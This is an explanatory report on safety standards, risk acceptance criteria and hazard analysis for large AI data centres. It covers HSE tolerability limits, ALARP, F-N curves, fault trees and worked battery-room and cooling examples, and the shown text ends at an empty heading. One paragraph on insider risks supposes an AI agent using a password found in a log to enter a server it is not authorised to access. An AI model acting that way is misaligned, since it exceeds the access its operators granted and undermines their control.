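# Safety standards and risk acceptance criteria for large AI compute infrastructure

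## What is a large AI facility, and what can go wrong there?

A large AI facility is a data centre, or a group of linked ones, built mainly to train or run advanced AI models. Safety standards are published technical specifications for building and operating such a facility without injuring people or destroying property. Risk acceptance criteria are rules, set in advance, that a company or regulator uses to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. The chemical, railway and nuclear industries have long used both. An AI facility has the dangers of any heavy industrial plant, especially fire and electricity, but it also holds software that thieves want and that can do damage far from the site.

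Training a model means running very large amounts of text, images or other data through it while adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Inference is the later work of using the trained model to answer users' requests.

### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing side of a site into four zones. The document is a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in July. It adapts the zones from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which AI data centres closely resemble.

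The computing zone contains the servers. Each holds several accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do AI arithmetic quickly. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. With so many parts, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failed server can halt a training run that has gone on for weeks. Operators therefore frequently save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to restart training from the beginning. Checkpoints also need protection, because each is another copy of the model's weights.

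The data storage zone holds checkpoints, training data and finished models on several tiers of disks, with faster tiers costing more. All data entering or leaving the facility passes through the access zone. A gateway receives users' requests, filters them and sends them to the right servers, while separate machines move bulk data in and out. Some high-security sites may cap the speed of outgoing traffic, which would slow down anyone trying to steal a large file.

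Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, grant permissions, keep logs and watch for odd behaviour. They can also reach each server through its baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. It lets them read the server's temperature and power draw, change its start-up settings, or turn it off and on remotely. An intruder who compromises the controller can do the same, at a level that much ordinary security software cannot reach.

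### Power, cooling, buildings and people

Guo and Tomlinson leave several areas to a separate effort: the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. These areas include most of what can burn, leak or electrocute someone.

A large AI facility's size depends on how much electricity its chips need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW) in late November 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, came second at 1,037 MW. These figures are for IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent. At the start of that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*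 (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The order is uncertain because Epoch expects only about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Data centres usually run at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so the computers alone at Colossus 2 would use roughly as much electricity as the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average.

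Sites on this scale need their own power equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists a 200 MW substation, a 1,000 MW substation and a gas turbine power plant at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2 has batteries, chillers and long arrays of fans around its halls, and its gas turbines are just across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

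Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Newman's *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* gives rack densities above 100 kilowatts, about the output of fifty domestic fan heaters in one cabinet. It is hard to remove that much heat with moving air, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. Technicians and contractors work around this equipment, and some have access to both the machinery and the data.

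The boundary of a facility is a matter of convention. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or an operator. A single training run can span several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. Such a run can use more power than one site can supply, but an attacker might intercept traffic on the long network links.

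### Who is responsible for what

One company rarely controls everything on a site. For example, the data centre builder Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings at Abilene. Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would sponsor the buildings, and a single large cloud company would lease them in full. The technology writer Siegler, citing a report by The Information, says the tenant is Oracle, which has a 15-year lease and rents the chips to OpenAI.

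| Role | What the party mainly controls | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Capital, the buildings, the terms of the lease | Partly Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Facility operator | Power, cooling, fire protection, entry to the site | Crusoe |
| Cloud provider | Chips, servers, networks, separation between tenants | Oracle |
| Model developer | Weights, training, agents, limits on use | OpenAI |
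| Customer | The purpose for which the model is used | Businesses and people who use OpenAI's models |

The roles are divided differently at other sites. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, owns the chips at Colossus 1, but its competitor Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor share Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's database, "owner" means the owner of the chips, who may neither own nor run the building.

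Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and operators. Users want their data kept private from everyone else. Model owners want to protect their weights, including from the people who run the machines. Operators have to protect the site from malicious code that a tenant might bring in. Each party therefore has reasons to limit what the others can see, which makes safety work harder. For example, a sound plan for a cooling failure during a training run needs the facility operator, who knows about the failure first; the cloud provider, who controls the servers; and the developer, who knows what the run is doing and whether it can stop without loss.

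### Hazard, risk, safety and security

Safety engineers use the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" in a strict sense. The usual reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

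A battery room illustrates the terms. The energy stored in the cells is a hazard. If a cell overheats, that is a hazardous event, and a technician working next to it is in a hazardous situation. The probability that the technician suffers burns depends on how often people are in the room, how often cells overheat, and whether people could get out in time. A gas detector with an alarm makes escape more likely but does not make cells overheat less often. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place.

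Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They also advise drafters to avoid the adjective "safe" where it adds nothing. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the latter as a promise that nothing can happen to them. The definition of safety leaves open how much risk is tolerable. Industries decide this in several ways, including through the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

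Business management standards define "risk" more broadly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. By that definition, a delayed product launch is a risk just as a fire is. They prefer the ISO/IEC guide for the most capable AI systems because it focuses on protecting people from harm. Under the broader definition, a company could report that it manages its risks well because it has protected its revenue and schedule, without saying how likely its systems are to hurt anyone.

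Security is protection against people who intend to do harm. The distinction from safety matters because these people adapt. An engineer can use past records to estimate how often a pump will fail, but such estimates are less reliable for theft because thieves look for weaknesses that the defenders overlooked. Safety and security can also conflict. When the power goes out, fire safety requires an exit that opens, while security favors keeping it locked.

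Unlike a regulation, a standard is not legally binding in itself. In its law on standardisation, the European Union (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard can become binding if a legislature writes it into law or a customer requires it in a contract. Newman, whose article promotes the standards of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), argues that governments should set the outcomes and industry bodies the engineering detail, because technology changes too fast for legislators to prescribe designs. This argument is reasonable for cable layouts and cooling loops, but weaker where people disagree about the outcome itself, such as how much risk a site's neighbours should bear.

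### Four kinds of loss

Physical accidents and grid disturbances are the most familiar failures at a large AI facility. For example, a battery cell can overheat and set fire to the cells around it, exposing staff to smoke. A fault can also make a 1,000 MW site disconnect from the grid within seconds. Power stations then produce more electricity than is being used, and grid operators have to restore the balance before the disturbance spreads to other customers.

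Adversaries may try to steal from an AI facility or sabotage it. An administrator with legitimate access might copy a model's weights to an outside server, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. Other attackers work remotely. Guo and Tomlinson cite the December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used software framework for AI, through a malicious component called torchtriton. They also describe model distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Saboteurs can also corrupt the training data to make the finished model unreliable.

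AI agents can act outside their authorised bounds without an equipment fault or an outside attacker. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers commonly confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited permissions. An agent repairing a faulty program might find a password in a log file and use it to enter a server it isn't authorised to access. Guo and Tomlinson class such agents as "insiders", along with employees and contractors, because they act from within, using access that someone has given them.

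Misuse and loss of control concern what the models do in the world. A customer might misuse a model to write software that disables a hospital's computers. This would harm patients even if the data centre worked perfectly and the model's weights stayed secure. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a model can no longer correct it or shut it down. The agent with the stolen password has broken its limits, but staff have not lost control of it as long as they can stop it and revoke the password.

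Some events will fall into more than one of these categories. An intruder who takes over the cooling controls commits sabotage and causes a physical accident. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on other hardware without the developer's filters and monitoring, so theft can lead to misuse.

### Why no single standard covers all four

Part of the explanation is that ISO/IEC recommend that each specialised standard keep to particular aspects and refer to broader standards for the rest. Electrical engineers writing a standard for circuit breakers, for example, are not expected to judge whether an AI model might help a criminal. The TIA's data centre standard, TIA-942, accordingly covers subjects such as power distribution, cooling, cabling and redundancy. An addendum for AI sites, on subjects including dense power supply and liquid cooling, was still in development when Newman wrote.

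Fewer standards exist for the other areas. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there is a lack of established standards and guidelines specific to the security of AI data centres, and their own draft is groundwork for future standards. For the models themselves, Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. The drafter of a standard for a narrow system can start from its intended use and work out the likely mistakes, which is harder for a general-purpose model because it has many more uses.

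Basic safety concepts also apply to some of these hazards better than others. ISO/IEC ask drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which they define as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This definition fits a technician who props open a fire door much better than a foreign intelligence service, which tries to be unpredictable, or an AI agent, which is not human. The available evidence also varies by hazard. Laboratories can burn batteries and record the results, but there is no long record of frontier models from which to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe.

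A common standard could still supply shared definitions and require the parties to exchange information. ISO/IEC already provide for basic safety standards of this general kind, which apply across many products. But a common standard could hardly supply a single test for every kind of loss, because the evidence and the responsible party differ between them. Events that involve more than one speciality need the most care. If an intruder in the management zone shut down every server at once, a security team would see a breach and the grid operator would see a sudden loss of demand. An assessment that followed only one team's standard would miss either the breach or the effect on the grid.

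## How do safety standards decide how much risk is acceptable?

Most safety standards set out a procedure but give no figure for acceptable risk. The company or regulator that follows the procedure has to set the limit. Industries have chosen quite different limits, and some use a rule about cost or effort instead. One rule may require a company to pay for a measure that another would let it skip.

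### The process step by step

Ziosi and colleagues describe a core sequence that most safety standards share. For a battery room at a data centre, the assessors first define the scope, meaning the equipment, people and activities they will look at. The people might include contractors and firefighters as well as the site's own technicians. The assessors then set the criteria for judging the results. They should do this before they have any results, because a company that already knows its risk can choose a limit just above it. A criterion may be a maximum frequency of deaths, or a design rule such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

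Next, the assessors identify the hazards and how each could cause harm. In the analysis, they estimate how often a harmful event will happen and how badly it will hurt people. IEC 31010, an international standard, describes techniques for these steps and helps assessors choose among them. In the evaluation, they compare the estimates with the criteria. If the risk is too high, engineers reduce it, and the assessors repeat the analysis because a new measure may introduce a new hazard. Review continues for as long as the plant runs, since equipment ages and better protection becomes available.

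ISO 31000 defines risk broadly, while ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51) defines it in terms of harm, so the two differ on what counts as dealing with a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk treatment", the term in ISO 31000, includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. An operator that insures its battery room has therefore treated a risk under ISO 31000, even though the technicians are in as much danger as before. Under Guide 51, only a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe counts as risk reduction.

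Guide 51 also ranks the measures. Designers should first remove or reduce the hazard through inherently safe design, such as by choosing cells that do not easily catch fire or keeping fewer of them near people. They should then add guards and protective devices, such as fire walls. Information for users, including warning signs and instructions, comes last. It protects only the people who read and follow it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a similar order for hazardous substances in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Employers should avoid the substance if they can, contain it if they cannot, and rely on protective equipment only when containment is not reasonably practicable.

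### Rights, costs and technology

HSE sorts regulators' criteria into three pure types. An equity-based criterion rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets a limit on the risk to any one person. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the monetary value of its benefit. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

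Risk caps, cost comparisons and rules demanding the best technology each have a weakness when used alone. A cap can lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases. Cost comparisons set no upper bound on risk and ignore the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable. A rule demanding the best technology would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions in its tolerability of risk framework. HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits, unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the tolerable region, people tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but expect the company to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and review it periodically. Risks in the broadly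 acceptable region are so small that HSE does not usually require further action to reduce them, although companies still have a legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures.

HSE attaches figures to the boundaries only for risks of death:

| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

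The framework began with nuclear power. HSE published the first version in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE explain publicly how it judged nuclear risks. The upper limit for workers came from existing practice and, according to the consultancy Risktec, approximated the risk that high-risk groups already faced. HSE compares the lower boundary of one in a million with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

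HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in 1999/2000, the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2026) reports 126 workers killed in Great Britain in 2025/26, which is less than 1 in 200,000 of a workforce of more than 30 million. An employer whose workers faced a risk just below 1 in 1,000 would therefore be within the limit but far more dangerous than almost any other.

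The limits also depend on the decision being made. For most proposed housing near chemical plants, HSE advises against planning permission if the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year. This is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public, partly because refusing permission for an unbuilt house costs little compared with altering an existing site.

HSE wrote the figures as guidelines for its own decisions, to be read with common sense, but industry uses them widely, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework to web pages, but it does not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

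### What "reasonably practicable" means

The legal test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. A section of underground roadway collapsed onto a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, as the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that compliance was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The Court of Appeal found for the widow.

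Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble". The owner could refuse a measure only if the two were in gross disproportion, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE interprets the two judgments as favouring safety. A company may still have to take a measure that costs £2 for every £1 of benefit, unless it can prove gross disproportion.

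The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to ALARP, the everyday term in the nuclear industry. Other countries have put the comparison of cost with risk into legislation. *Risk assessment process*, a chapter of an open textbook from CAUL OER Collective, quotes a statutory test of whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

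HSE lets a company count the costs of installation, operation, maintenance and lost production as a sacrifice. The company may not take its ability to pay into account, so a struggling start-up has to meet the same standard as a rich cloud provider. If the company can fit a device during planned maintenance, it should not count the cost of a special shutdown. For example, an AI developer could hardly claim the cost of interrupting a training run if a scheduled stop was due the following week. When several options pass the test, the company has to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

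In most workplaces, the company adopts relevant good practice, such as an approved code or a published standard, instead of doing this calculation itself. It assumes that the drafters have already balanced risk against cost. HSE warns, however, that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good practice. Good practice may also be out of date, or may not cover a new combination of hazards. In such cases companies have to make their own case, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduces to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why has it not done it?

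ALARP may allow more risk at an existing site than at a new one, because changes usually cost more after construction. An architect can move a battery room away from an occupied hall on a drawing at little cost, but the cost of moving it once built may be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The design stage is therefore especially important for companies that build quickly, since a safety measure they could have been obliged to include may become too expensive to require later.

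The European Commission challenged the British wording before the EU Court of Justice in case C-127/05. An EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work, and the Commission argued that the British clause weakened this duty. The Court dismissed the action in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the clause fell short of the directive. The British test therefore remained in place, but the Court did not endorse any particular way of weighing money against risk.

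### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not measure whether people die separately or together. Suppose that each of 5,000 people living near a site has a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by an accident there each year. That risk is the same whether, on average, small accidents kill one person every 200 years or an explosion kills all 5,000 once in a million years.

Engineers plot a site's accident risk on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. An accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills ten or more, so the curve never rises as N increases. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve goes above the line at any point.

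HSE proposes one point on such a line. For a single major industrial activity, it would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

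To turn this point into a line, the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites assumes a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic axes. Accidents with ten times as many deaths then have to be ten times rarer:

F = 0.01 / N

The limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in 10,000 for those that kill 100 or more. A limit that fell faster as deaths rose would give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone justify. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. But in its guidance for chemical sites, HSE cites research that questioned building this aversion into a formula, and prefers to use the expected number of deaths as a guide. The guidance also records a policy of not enforcing risk reductions where the only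 concern was the number of people who might die together, so the 50-death criterion was weaker in practice than its wording suggests.

### A worked example: the battery room

In a hypothetical example, fifty people work near a battery room. A serious fire there has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and would kill two of them. A new protective system would reduce that probability to 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years.

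| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk now | 1/1,000 × 2/50 | 1 in 25,000 a year |
| Individual risk with the measure | 1/10,000 × 2/50 | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Deaths averted | (0.002 − 0.0002) × 20 | 0.036 |
| Value of deaths averted | 0.036 × £2,264,000 | £81,504 |
| Highest cost at a factor of 3 | £81,504 × 3 | £244,512 |
| Highest cost at a factor of 10 | £81,504 × 10 | £815,040 |

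HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the value of £2,264,000 per fatal injury, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of it represents loss of life and quality of life, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The multipliers are disproportion factors, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a measure becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for them. Its nuclear specialists start from the figures HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. A factor of 3 therefore seems reasonable for this room, but the bill could rise to the level set by a factor of 10 if an inspector judged the danger much greater.

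Both individual risks are in the tolerable region, so the operator must install the system if it costs £200,000 and can probably refuse it if it costs £5 million. The average applies to each worker only if all 50 are equally exposed. If the fire would always kill the same two technicians, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the limit for workers, and the other 48 face none. HSE asks assessors to consider a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, which would show the technicians' higher risk.

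Avoided property damage can also change the result. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* requires companies to subtract savings, including avoided damage, from the cost of a measure. If the fire would also destroy £50 million of computing equipment, the system prevents an expected loss of £900,000 over 20 years. At a factor of 3, the operator would then have to pay up to about £1.14 million. At an AI site, the value of the chips may therefore justify more spending on fire protection than the value placed on the workers' lives does.

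The table also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to benefits in later years. At the 1.5 per cent rate that HSE's checklist allows for safety benefits, the £81,504 falls to about £70,000. Errors in the fire frequency could matter much more. The checklist warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this is not compelling evidence against a measure. For example, a net cost of £1 million is about 12 times the benefit, which exceeds a disproportion factor of 10, but a modest error in the estimated frequency could reverse the result.

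### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Civil aviation's best-known risk target covers aircraft systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration expect a catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Such a condition would typically destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board. A single failure must not be able to cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

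Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from accident history. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowed risk equally among them. Because the limit applies per condition and per flight hour, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year with all 100 conditions at the limit would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of such an accident each year.

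The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2017) links its decision framework to HSE's but has its own numerical targets. Its Safety Assessment Principles set a basic safety level, which new plants should at least meet, and a much lower objective. For any person outside the site, the basic safety level for the risk of death from accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in a million. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The 1 in 100,000 level is ten times stricter than the limit on HSE's extrapolated F-N line.

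An operator that meets the level must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in British nuclear regulation than in the American system. They report that US operators have to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the frequency of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. These figures limit events at a reactor rather than the risk to a person, so a regulator could not simply copy them to another industry. For misuse and loss of control, AI developers have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards.

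### Alternatives to ALARP

Radiation protection usually uses the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), with economic and social factors taken into account. HSE applies the same test of gross disproportion to "achievable" as to "practicable", so it treats neither as stricter.

French railways developed a comparative rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, so one part can carry more risk if another carries less. The rule avoids arguments about the value of a life, but it requires a comparable system with a known safety record. If that system is unsafe, the rule allows the new one to be just as unsafe. Few existing sites are comparable to a 1,000 MW AI campus.

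Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from German railway practice, starts from the natural death rate of children and young teenagers, the age group with the lowest mortality, which is taken as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system should add no more than a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to any individual's risk of death. This limit is easy to check and the same for everyone, but the rule doesn't require considering whether a cheap measure could reduce the risk further.

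These rules lead to different decisions about the battery room. Under minimum endogenous mortality, the original risk of 1 in 25,000 is too high and the reduced risk of 1 in 250,000 is acceptable. Under GAMAB, the operator would not have to install the new system if a comparable older room was just as dangerous. Under ALARP, the decision depends on the system's price.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Read literally, this would require every feasible improvement regardless of cost, which is stricter than ALARP. However, the article limits this duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and it requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". It gives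 no number for acceptable risk, so providers still need a criterion from somewhere else.

### Objections to cost-benefit tests and risk matrices

HSE says its value for preventing a fatality measures what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Its 2001 benchmark of £1 million means that cutting an average person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to that person. Many people object to putting a price on life, but valuing small risk reductions this way does not mean the regulator would let a known individual die to save money. This defence is weaker when the people at risk gain nothing from the activity and never agreed to the exchange, so the framework also sets upper limits on risk that no benefit can override.

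Rare disasters are harder to assess because the result depends heavily on a frequency that no one can observe directly. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected benefit of eliminating the explosion is £9,283 at 2003 values. Even if that benefit is multiplied by 10, the company would have to spend no more than about £93,000. If the true frequency were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be about £9.3 million.

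HSE limits what a cost-benefit analysis can justify. The analysis cannot make an ALARP case on its own, and it cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. A company also cannot use it to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. These limits work well where good practice exists but help less with a new technology, and people disagree about whether anyone can apply ALARP to an AI catastrophe without a credible estimate of its frequency.

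The company also usually makes the first calculation itself, and it has an interest in the result. The lack of a fixed disproportion factor makes this worse, since a company can argue for 2 where an inspector would choose 10. A fixed factor would be more predictable but would ignore differences in danger and uncertainty. Being open about the assumptions partly helps. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* includes a tool officials can use to set out public concerns about a risk explicitly, rather than leave them hidden in a single calculation.

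Many assessors avoid such sums by using a risk matrix, a grid that plots bands of likelihood against bands of severity. They place each hazard in a cell, often coloured green, amber or red. The bands can hide large differences in risk. Suppose one severity band covers accidents with one to ten deaths, and the boundary between two likelihood bands is 1 in 100 a year. A fire that would kill nine people at 1 in 110 a year gets a lower rating than one that would kill one person at 1 in 90, although its expected death toll is about seven times higher. Assessors can also make a red hazard look amber by splitting it into several smaller scenarios.

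Defenders of risk matrices value them for sorting a long list of hazards quickly and getting people with different expertise to discuss the same hazards. These benefits justify using matrices for screening, but not for deciding that a serious risk is acceptable. Similarly, under HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, qualitative methods may be enough for low risks, but the operator should quantify a risk more fully the closer it comes to the intolerable boundary. To guard against splitting, HSE tells companies to assess the whole system together rather than each hazard or location in isolation.

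## How are the hazards of an AI facility analysed?

An operator can apply an acceptance criterion only to the accidents it has thought of. The battery-room calculation began with a known fire and an assumed probability, but at a real site someone has to work out what can go wrong, how, and how often. Engineers call this hazard analysis. Its main techniques start from different points, such as a component, an accident or a command. Most are decades old, but their use on the most capable AI models is still limited, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

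### Searching part by part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer starts by listing each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. A coolant pump, for example, might stop, run slowly or leak. The engineer usually scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and deals with the worst-scoring failures first. FMEA is good at finding single points of failure, such as one valve that all the coolant passes through. However, it usually considers failures one at a time, so it can miss two faults that are harmless separately but serious together.

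A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry, begins with the design drawings. Designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant section by section, applying guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" to what should happen there. "Less flow" to a row of racks might suggest a clogged filter, or a valve that a contractor left half shut. HAZOP finds operating errors that a list of part failures may omit, but it takes a lot of experts' time. Because the team looks for departures from the intended design, it can overlook flaws in the design itself.

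### A fault tree for loss of cooling

A fault tree begins with an accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The example below is for a liquid-cooled hall with one running pump and one standby pump. All the probabilities are invented.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
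|---|---|---|
| Running pump breaks down | Assumed | 0.1 a year |
| Standby pump fails to start | Assumed | 0.01 per attempt |
| Both pumps out (AND) | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 a year |
| Grid supply to the pumps fails | Assumed | 0.2 a year |
| Backup power fails to start | Assumed | 0.005 per attempt |
| No power to the pumps (AND) | 0.2 × 0.005 | 0.001 a year |
| Large coolant leak | Assumed | 0.0005 a year |
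| Loss of cooling (OR) | 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0005 | 0.0025 a year |

The hall therefore loses cooling about once in 400 years. Adding the probabilities of the three branches overstates the result, because two branches could occur in the same year, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 is a much bigger assumption. It is correct only if the standby pump is equally likely to start whatever stopped the running one. But both pumps move the same coolant, so sludge that jams one may jam the other. They may also share a controller with a software fault, or a technician who fitted the same wrong seal to both. Suppose that one breakdown in 20 has a cause that disables the standby pump as well. The probability of losing both pumps is then:

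0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595 a year

This is almost six times the earlier figure, and it raises the total to 0.00745, or about once in 134 years. Engineers call the loss of several pumps to one shared cause a common-cause failure. A third pump would hardly help if the shared cause disables all three, because the probability of losing every pump would fall only from 0.00595 to 0.00501. If failures were independent, it would fall a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001. Separate filters, or a standby pump of a different make, would probably be a better use of the money. Sabotage is an extreme case, because an intruder who controls the cooling system can stop every pump.

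### What happens after cooling is lost

An event tree works forwards from an event such as the loss of cooling. Each branch represents the success or failure of a safeguard. If the automatic system that switches off the servers before they overheat fails once in 100 attempts, the probability that the hall overheats is 0.00745 × 0.01, or about 1 in 13,400 a year. The nuclear and aviation industries combine event trees with fault trees in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), as Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*.

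An event tree includes only the branches the analyst thinks of, and its definition of success can be too narrow. An analyst concerned only with the data hall would mark as safe the branch in which every server switches off, even though this disturbs the grid.

A bow-tie diagram puts the loss of cooling in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws barriers across the connecting lines, such as the standby pump on the left and the automatic shutdown on the right. Staff can then see on one page what the safeguards are and who maintains each one. Bow-ties often contain no probabilities, and they can hide common causes of failure. Two barriers on separate lines look independent even if both rely on the same temperature sensor.

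### Accidents in which nothing breaks

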